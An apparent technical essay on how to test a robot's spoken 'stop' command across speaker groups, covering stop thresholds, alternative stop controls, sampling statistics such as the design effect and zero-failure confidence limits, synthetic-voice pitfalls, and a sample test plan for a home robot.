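With a threshold of 1%, sounds that only just reach it cause 99 needless stops for every needed one. That may be acceptable for an empty robot arm that can resume in seconds. If the arm is carrying hot oil and a needless stop does a third as much harm as a missed one, the threshold rises to 25%. For a wheelchair in the middle of a road, a needless stop could be as dangerous as a missed one, which puts the threshold at 50%.

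Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall, so Ding and colleagues had a Unitree G1 humanoid come to a balanced standstill instead. A robot in mid-step may have to put its foot down first, and halting too abruptly can also make it fall. When the researchers cut off communication in 12 trials, the robot stopped in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. But the stop depends on balancing software that nobody has certified for safety.

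Operators may also disable a stop that keeps interrupting them. Suppose a threshold of 1% catches 99% of real commands, but 30% of workplaces switch the feature off, so it catches only 69% overall. If a threshold of 5% catches 95% and only 2% of workplaces switch it off, it catches 93% overall. These numbers are invented, but they show why developers need to measure what people do after weeks of needless stops.

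Often the best solution is to make needless stops less disruptive. A robot could slow down when the probability that someone gave a stop command reaches 1% and halt only at a higher probability, or it could keep its grip on a load while the rest of the arm stops.

### Ways to stop a robot without a recognized word

| Method | What it needs from people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Button | Reaching and pressing it | Little use to someone who is pinned or can't use their hands |
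| Switch suited to the user | One reliable movement | A spasm may trigger it, and fatigue may prevent its use |
| Second person with a button | Constant attention | The person may hesitate |
| Stop on any shout | A loud voice | It misses quiet speakers and reacts to other noise |
| Automatic proximity stop | No deliberate action | It doesn't suit robots that have to touch people |

For a disabled user, the switch should match a movement they can make quickly even when frightened or tired. Some people find it easier to let go than to press, and they could use a control that keeps the robot moving only while they hold it. That control would be dangerous for someone whose hand clenches in a spasm, so the user needs to try the switch before relying on it.

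A second person can help if the user can neither speak clearly nor operate a switch, but may be slow to intervene. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly et al., 2025) describes workshops in which dancers with disabilities improvised with robot arms while colleagues held emergency stop buttons. When an arm touched one dancer's back, the colleague holding the button looked distressed but didn't press it. She later said she had trusted the dancer's judgment.

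In another session, the team played a recorded movement on the wrong robot, and the arm moved toward a resting dancer's legs. People in the room showed growing concern for about ten seconds before the person holding the stop button stopped the arm close to the dancer's thigh. Even after the arm stopped, the person holding the button wasn't sure she had pressed it properly.

ISO 13850 requires a design that lets people activate the stop without first considering the effects. The workshops show that this is hard in practice, because the person holding the button may worry about spoiling what someone else is doing. Practice runs would help, as would an agreement not to criticize needless stops.

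A robot that stops on any shout doesn't need to recognize a word, so an accent or imprecise consonants should matter less. But it would fail people with Parkinson's disease who can't raise their voice. It could also stop whenever colleagues laughed or called to each other, so this approach suits a quiet home better than a factory.

Automatic proximity stops don't depend on the voice. The light curtain used by Ding and colleagues, which detects anyone who crosses its beams, responds in 11 milliseconds, before a person could finish saying "stop". The humanoid takes much longer to halt. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 meters per second, a person covers about 1.8 meters in the estimated worst-case response time of 1.1 seconds, so the curtain has to be at least that far from the robot. If the response takes 1.3 seconds, as in the slowest communication test, the distance is 2.1 meters. A robot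 walking toward the person would need more space.

A reliable proximity stop also allows a higher threshold for stopping in response to speech. If it prevents 90% of the harm from missed commands, a miss is 9.9 times as harmful as a needless stop instead of 99 times, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. However, proximity stops can interfere with tasks that require contact, such as feeding someone. They also can't detect that a robot is about to bring the wrong medication.

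### Stopping for a bystander

A robot that obeys only its enrolled operator should still stop for other people in danger. The test plan from VALU3S, a European research project, describes a robot for workers with disabilities that takes spoken orders only from the operator with the microphone but halts if anyone enters the zone closest to it. If several people are nearby, the person in the most dangerous zone determines how the robot behaves.

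The European Union regulation makes a similar distinction for machines with several control positions. Using one position normally blocks the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops. The rule is about physical controls, but the same reasoning applies to voices, because a bystander next to a swinging arm can be hit no matter who is in charge of the robot.

Checking identity can also reject the operator, as the wake-word test by Hu and colleagues showed. It makes more sense to accept "stop" from any voice and check identity only before restarting.

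The strongest objection to letting any voice stop a machine concerns wheelchairs and other machines that move their user. A stranger could strand someone in a wheelchair, as a joke or to harass them. A stranger's "stop" is also weaker evidence of danger on a busy street, where a parent may be calling to a child. The chair could respond by slowing down and letting its user cancel the stop with a switch. A factory robot should halt completely, because a prank there usually wastes only some production time.

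## Choosing speakers for an evaluation

Suppose a company asks 20 people to say "stop" 50 times each and reports how its robot responded to the 1,000 commands. If the robot misses most of one person's first ten attempts, it will probably miss most of the other 40 too, so those 40 recordings add little evidence about how it would respond to anyone else.

Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

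$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of clips per speaker, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two clips from the same speaker. The correlation is 0 if a miss on one clip makes a miss on another no more likely, and 1 if the robot catches either all of a person's clips or none. Dividing the number of clips by the design effect gives the number of clips, each from a different person, that would be equally informative. With *m* = 50 and *ρ* = 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the company's 1,000 clips count as about 93.

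| Speakers | Clips per speaker | Total clips | Count as, if *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the correlation between recordings from the same person is 0.2, recordings from 20 people can never count as more than 100 independent recordings (20 divided by 0.2), however many clips each person records. At the same correlation, the 575 recordings from 47 people in the OK Aura test set count as about 177 independent recordings.

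The correlation depends on how much a device's miss rate varies between speakers. For a yes-or-no result, *ρ* is the variance in miss rates between speakers divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average miss rate. The robot in the emergency example missed "stop" half the time for one speaker in ten and almost never for the rest, so *ρ* is about 0.39, and the company's 1,000 clips would count as only 50.

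Ignoring the correlation between utterances makes results look much more certain than they are. In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, Liu and Peng (2019) simulated two recognizers transcribing 3,000 utterances, grouped in blocks of 30 with a correlation of 0.2 within each block. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which treat every utterance as independent, contained the true difference between the recognizers only 54% of the time.

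Their solution is to resample whole blocks of clips, such as all those from one speaker. The computer draws speakers at random, possibly picking the same person more than once, and recalculates the result from all of their clips. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the simulation, these intervals contained the true difference 95% of the time and were 2.6 times as wide as intervals that treat clips as independent. This matches the square root of the design effect, which is 6.8 for blocks of 30. If a dataset has no speaker labels, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) estimates which utterances belong together and resamples those groups.

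A small panel of speakers with many clips each can still be useful for comparing models. Lin and colleagues' VIBE study of assumptions about speakers used one clip from each of 406 people, then repeated the accent test with 24 people who had each read 400 sentences. If clips from the same speaker had a correlation of 0.2, those 9,600 clips would be equivalent to about 119 independent ones. The two tests ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.76. But the second test had only four people per accent, too few to show how a model treats an accent in general.

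### What a perfect score shows

Suppose a robot would fail a share *f* of the people in some group. If testers pick *n* of them at random, the chance that nobody fails is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the share who would fail:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Speakers, none of whom fail | Upper limit on the share who would |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
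| 299 | 1% |

If a robot responds correctly to all *n* speakers in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of people it fails is about 3/*n* when *n* is above about 30. For three speakers, the exact limit is about 63%, so the perfect "stop" result from three participants is compatible with a robot that fails most people.

The testers have to decide beforehand what counts as a person "failing", such as the robot missing three of their 15 commands. Extra commands help them judge each person more accurately but don't increase *n*, the number of people tested.

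Requiring zero failures also rejects many good systems. A robot that fails 1% of people has only a 55% chance of passing a test with 59 speakers. Testing more people makes it possible to allow some failures while keeping the upper limit on the failure rate at 5%.

| Failures allowed | Speakers needed | Chance of passing if 1% of people would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
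| 3 | 153 | 93% |

### The cost of combined groups

Six accents, three age bands and two genders make 36 combined groups. A test with 59 speakers in each group needs 2,124 speakers. Splitting each group by whether speakers have a speech disorder doubles that to 4,248. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) points out that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, while the number of people available for each group shrinks.

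A cheaper plan is to recruit 59 people for each of the six accents, 354 in total, and spread them evenly across ages and genders. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5% for each accent, 2.5% for each age band and 1.7% for each gender. But each combination of accent, age band and gender has only about ten people, so its limit is 26%.

A statistical model can estimate failure rates for the combined groups from the same 354 people. In its simplest form, it gives every accent, age band and gender its own effect on the odds of failure. Suppose the odds are 1 to 50 in the reference group, one accent doubles them and being over 75 triples them. The model predicts odds of 6 to 50, or an 11% chance of failure, for people over 75 with that accent, even if few of them took part. This version estimates nine numbers instead of 36, plus a term for each speaker if people record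 several clips.

Testers can recruit fewer speakers if they assume that accent has the same effect at every age. That assumption was wrong in the Dutch study by Zhang and colleagues, where recognizers made more errors on southern than northern readers among older people but not among teenagers. A model without a term for the combination of accent and age would underestimate the errors for older southerners. Testers can add such terms where earlier research suggests they are needed, and recruit extra people to estimate them.

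Another way to save is to oversample the people most likely to have trouble. Suppose a robot fails 20 of 50 people with dysarthria and 1 of 50 people without it. The failure rate in the sample is 21%, but if 1% of customers have dysarthria, the estimate for all customers is

$$0.01 \times 0.40 + 0.99 \times 0.02 \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4%. The sample can support both the 40% figure for people with dysarthria and the 2.4% figure for customers. The raw 21% describes neither.

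Sequential testing saves the most time on bad systems. If a system must have no failures to pass, but would fail for one person in five, testers will need five people on average to find the first failure, and can then stop.

Stopping early to declare success is riskier. Suppose a company tests 59 people, adds 34 more if anyone fails, and adds another 31 if a second person fails, applying the limits in the table above each time. A robot that fails exactly 5% of people would pass at one of these three points about 9% of the time, compared with under 5% for a single test. A plan with several chances to pass needs stricter limits at each one, chosen before testing starts.

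### Who takes part

These calculations assume that testers draw people at random from the group, but most studies rely on volunteers. An advertisement in a voice assistant's app won't reach people who gave up on the assistant because it never understood them. Recruiting through clinics, schools and community groups reaches more of them, especially if testers visit people at home.

Testers can also lose the hardest cases after recruiting speakers. According to the dataset page for Fair-Speech, Meta's *Speech Fairness Dataset* (2023), annotators flagged unintelligible recordings and did not transcribe them. That makes sense for a transcription dataset, but it can remove the speech that recognizers handle worst. A test of the command "stop" doesn't need to exclude these recordings, because the tester already knows what the person was trying to say.

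Children take extra effort to recruit. Sekkat and colleagues found it hard to hire them for the Sonos dataset and accepted about half as many recordings from each child as from most adults. Parents helped with the sessions and received the payment.

A broad age band can hide which ages are missing. In WildASR, a benchmark from *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the English recordings of "older adults" come from people aged 50 and over. All seven recognizers had a word error rate (WER) below 3% on these recordings, but this is weak evidence of how well they recognize people in their eighties.

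A good score on a public test set may depend partly on its particular speakers, which is a reason to use newly recorded, held-out speakers. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) examined places where a benchmark's official transcript disagrees with the audio. Many recognizers reproduced the official version more often when a cloned voice of a benchmark speaker read the words than when a generic voice read them. The effect often weakened with cloned voices of new speakers from similar recordings.

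### Labels and privacy

People's own descriptions are usually the best labels for ethnicity, gender and first language. For accent strength, ratings by several listeners may be more useful, because people often don't notice their own accent. Testers can measure pitch from the recordings instead of using gender as a stand-in.

Labels guessed from other data are less reliable. Patel and colleagues mention a study that used American ZIP codes as a proxy for race. Suppose a robot fails 20 of 100 people with one accent and 5 of 100 with another, a gap of 15 points. If software mislabels a random 20% of each group, the measured rates become 17% and 8%, and the gap shrinks to 9 points. But if its only mistake is to put 20 of the 80 successful speakers from the first group into the second, the rates become 25% and about 4%, and the gap grows to 21 points. According to *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024),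 testers can't tell from the observed data how large this kind of error could be without further assumptions.

A yes-or-no label for disability is too crude. In tests by Alsayegh and Masood, accuracy depended heavily on how severe the speaker's dysarthria was. Suppose a robot fails for none of the speakers with mild dysarthria and 60% of those with severe dysarthria. Its failure rate would be 10% on a panel of 50 mild and 10 severe cases, but 40% on a panel of 20 mild and 40 severe cases.

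Testers should record the severity of a speech impairment as well as its cause, since a quiet voice and imprecise consonants create different problems. A speech therapist can rate severity, or listeners can write down what they hear. Using the robot's own recognizer to define the severity bands would be circular, because "severe" would then mean that the recognizer had failed. The day and time of testing also matter for people whose speech varies.

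Fair-Speech uses numbers instead of names, but friends could still recognize a speaker's voice. Detailed labels also make speakers easier to identify, because a dataset may contain only one 82-year-old with Parkinson's disease and a particular first language. It helps to publish broad categories and store the detailed labels separately from the audio.

Participants should also know what the recordings are for. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the people in two collections they used had agreed to speech research but not explicitly to tests of bias. Privacy concerns may affect who takes part. Fair-Speech excludes residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington, about 50 million people. Meta doesn't explain why, but all three states have laws on biometric data.

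When a speaker says "stop" during a test, the robot can save the result without keeping the audio. This protects the speaker's privacy, but the developer can't replay the command after a software update. Testers can ask speakers for separate permission to keep the audio and still let those who refuse take part.

### Whether synthetic voices give the same results

Recognizers often rank in much the same order when tested on synthetic voices as on recorded ones. *Synthetic Twins* tested 19 recognizers on Turkish sentences read by people and by software. With a stock voice from one generator, about 17 of the 171 pairs of recognizers came out in the wrong order. With another generator's clones of the original speakers, only about four did. However, the recognizers ranged from very small to large, so many pairs were easy to order.

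The error rates can still be far off. Of the three generators in the study, VoxCPM2 produced the clones that were most similar to the real speakers and best reproduced which sentences were hard. But their average word error rate (WER) was about 10 points too low, so the whole set estimated the true rate only as well as three real recordings would. Synthetic speech can also cause errors that real speech doesn't, as happened in 23% to 29% of the individual results with the XTTS generator, and a developer could waste time fixing them.

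The order can even reverse. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Whisper-small on real and cloned voices of children aged 7 to 12.

| Version of Whisper-small | WER, real children | WER, cloned children |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.8% | 7.7% |
| Trained further on real children | 8.8% | 4.4% |
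| Trained further on cloned children | 16.4% | 2.1% |

The third version makes about half as many errors as the second on cloned voices, but nearly twice as many on real children's voices. It had probably learned the generator's speech patterns, since the same software produced its training voices and the cloned test voices. The synthetic sentences were also easier because the researchers removed words such as "um" and "uh". Goodarzi and colleagues conclude that developers should always pair synthetic tests with tests on real children.

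The main danger in using synthetic voices to compare groups is that some are much easier to recognize than the people they represent. Tay and colleagues generated child speech from the transcripts of real recordings. Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real recordings. Its error rate for speakers with non-native accents was 4.1%, so someone who tested only synthetic child speech would have concluded that children were no harder to recognize than those speakers. The synthetic speech had the high pitch of children's voices but not their hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

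Voices generated from written descriptions can also be too similar to one another. In *Beyond Controllability*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly prompted seven open-source generators for broad types of voice, such as "a female voice". All seven produced less varied voices than those in real recordings. On a scale where higher numbers mean more variety, Qwen3-TTS scored 25.2 for boys and 6.5 for girls. Because the generated girls' voices are so alike, 59 clips of them cannot replace recordings of 59 girls.

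The generated voices also failed to match many of the descriptions. A classifier recognized the requested South Asian, South African or Australian and New Zealand accents less often than chance in at least four of the seven systems. It also recognized requested elderly voices less often than chance in four. A tester who doesn't listen to the output could report results for older South Asian speakers that came from younger voices with North American accents.

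Voice cloning avoids some of these problems because every voice starts with a real person. But it saves little work for a one-word command, because finding the person takes most of the effort and recording them saying "stop" takes a few seconds.

### Which number to report

The average result, the largest gap between groups and the worst group's result can support different conclusions. Patel and colleagues trained a Dutch speech recognizer on adult speech, then trained it again after altering the speed and spectrum of the recordings. They tested both versions on five groups of speakers talking to a machine.

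| WER | Original training | Altered recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five groups | 49.2% | 41.4% |
| Best group (native teenagers) | 38.6% | 26.4% |
| Worst group (non-native adults) | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| Largest gap | 20.8 points | 28.0 points |

The second version made fewer errors for every group, but the largest gap between groups grew because teenagers benefited most. As in the Fair-Speech tests, the less accurate recognizer had the smaller gap. Gaps still help show who benefits from an improvement.

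Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the largest gap also tends to overstate real differences. If a robot fails 5% of people in every one of the 36 combined groups, a test with 59 people per group will still show, by chance, an average gap of about 11.5 points between the highest and lowest observed failure rates. With ten people per group, the average gap will be about 23 points.

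Ordinary resampling doesn't solve this, because the intervals are centered on a figure that is already too large. Lum and colleagues instead recommend reporting the variance between groups after removing the part due to chance:

$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}$$

Small groups have larger sampling variance, so the correction matters most when a test has many small groups. The full method also corrects for the extra variation that resampling adds. On an income dataset, it removed apparently significant differences in a model's performance between groups.

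Patel and colleagues recommend reporting the median error, the standard deviation, and each group's relative gap from the best-served group. These measures work reasonably well for long transcripts but less well for a short command like "stop". If a robot misses every command from 10% of speakers and recognizes every command from the rest, the median miss rate is zero. The relative gap is also unstable when the best-served group has almost no misses, since miss rates of 0.1% and 1% differ by a factor of ten.

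For a safety-related command, the most useful headline figure is the worst group's failure rate, reported with its upper limit and the number of speakers. The highest rate among many groups is partly due to chance, so it tends to overstate that group's true rate. This error is on the cautious side, and testers can check for it by recruiting new people from the group. They should also publish the other groups' results so that readers can calculate an average for their own customers.

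### A test plan for a home robot's "stop"

This plan is for a small wheeled robot that moves at up to half a meter per second. The robot has a stop button and a detector for the word "stop" that works without a wake word. The exact numbers are a matter of judgment, and a heavier robot, or one that can carry hot drinks, would need stricter ones.

The main test has 558 people in six groups of 93. None of them has contributed speech to the detector's training data.

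| Group | Spread recruitment across |
|---|---|
| Adults under 75 with widely recognized accents | High and low voices |
| Adults under 75 with dialects that recognizers often get wrong | Several dialects and regions |
| Non-native speakers under 75 | First languages and fluency |
| Children aged 5 to 10 | Each year of age |
| Adults aged 75 and over | Regions and levels of fitness |
| People with mild or moderate dysarthria | Causes and severity |

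Someone who fits two groups counts only in the one they were recruited for. People with severe dysarthria take part in separate sessions, where they try other controls as well as the spoken stop. A general detector would probably miss the command from many of them, so it can't be relied on for this group, whatever the evaluation finds. A larger study could add people who stutter.

A published WER can't replace this test. Recognizers in the WildASR study had WERs of 39% to 74% on very short English utterances, a category that includes commands such as "stop". A single-word detector should do much better, but the developer has to show that it does.

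At the start of each session, the robot drives toward a line on the floor, and the tester asks the person to make it stop but doesn't suggest a word. This attempt doesn't count toward the result, but it shows whether people say "stop", "wait" or something else. Each person then says "stop" 15 times, with the conditions in random order.

| Distance | Background | Voice | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
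| 1 meter | Robot's motors | Normal | 3 |
| 4 meters | Robot's motors | Normal | 3 |
| 4 meters | Motors and television | Raised | 3 |
| 4 meters | Motors and television | Shouted | 3 |
| Next room, door open | Robot's motors | Shouted | 3 |

The motors run during every test because people only need to stop a robot that is moving. Half of each group does the test in a carpeted living room and half in a tiled kitchen, which has more echo. In WildASR, simulating a distant speaker in a room raised the average word error rate on English sentences from 4.1% to 15.8%. People who can't shout use the loudest voice they can manage comfortably, and their results still count. Anyone who gets tired can finish on another day.

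An attempt succeeds if the robot stops within one second of the end of the word. At half a meter per second, it travels at most half a meter in that time. The robot fails for a person if it misses three or more of their 15 commands. If its true miss rate for that person is 1%, it has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of failing. If the rate is 50%, it will almost always fail. A robot that understands a person's normal voice but misses all three of their shouts from the same distance also fails. The rule is less reliable at detecting moderate problems, because a robot that misses 20% of a person's commands would fail only about 60% of the time. This is one reason the robot also needs a button.

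The robot passes if it fails for no more than one person in each group. For each group, a pass gives 95% confidence that the robot would fail for fewer than about 5% of similar people, provided that the recruits are reasonably representative. Allowing one failure per group makes a good robot much more likely to pass. A robot that would fail for 0.2% of people in every group has a 91% chance of passing in all six, compared with 49% if each group had 59 people and no failures were allowed. Testers can stop as soon as the robot fails for a second person in any group, but they can't declare a pass until all 558 people have finished.

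The robot also has to avoid needless stops. If it makes none in *T* hours of household sound, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about 3/*T* per hour, so 72 hours without one would put the limit at about one per day. The sound should include television, children playing and phrases containing "stop", such as "bus stop". It should come from many homes, because recordings from one home may not represent other homes, just as many clips from one speaker may not represent other speakers.

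Paying participants $40 an hour, the top rate in the Sonos project, would cost about $11,000 for half-hour sessions. Recruitment and staff would add a lot to that.

If the robot fails in one group, the developer can use that group's recordings to find the cause and improve the detector. The developer then needs to retest with 93 new people from that group, because success with the original speakers wouldn't show that the improvement works for anyone else. The developer also needs to at least replay the other groups' recordings to the robot's microphones, in case the change made the detector worse for those groups.
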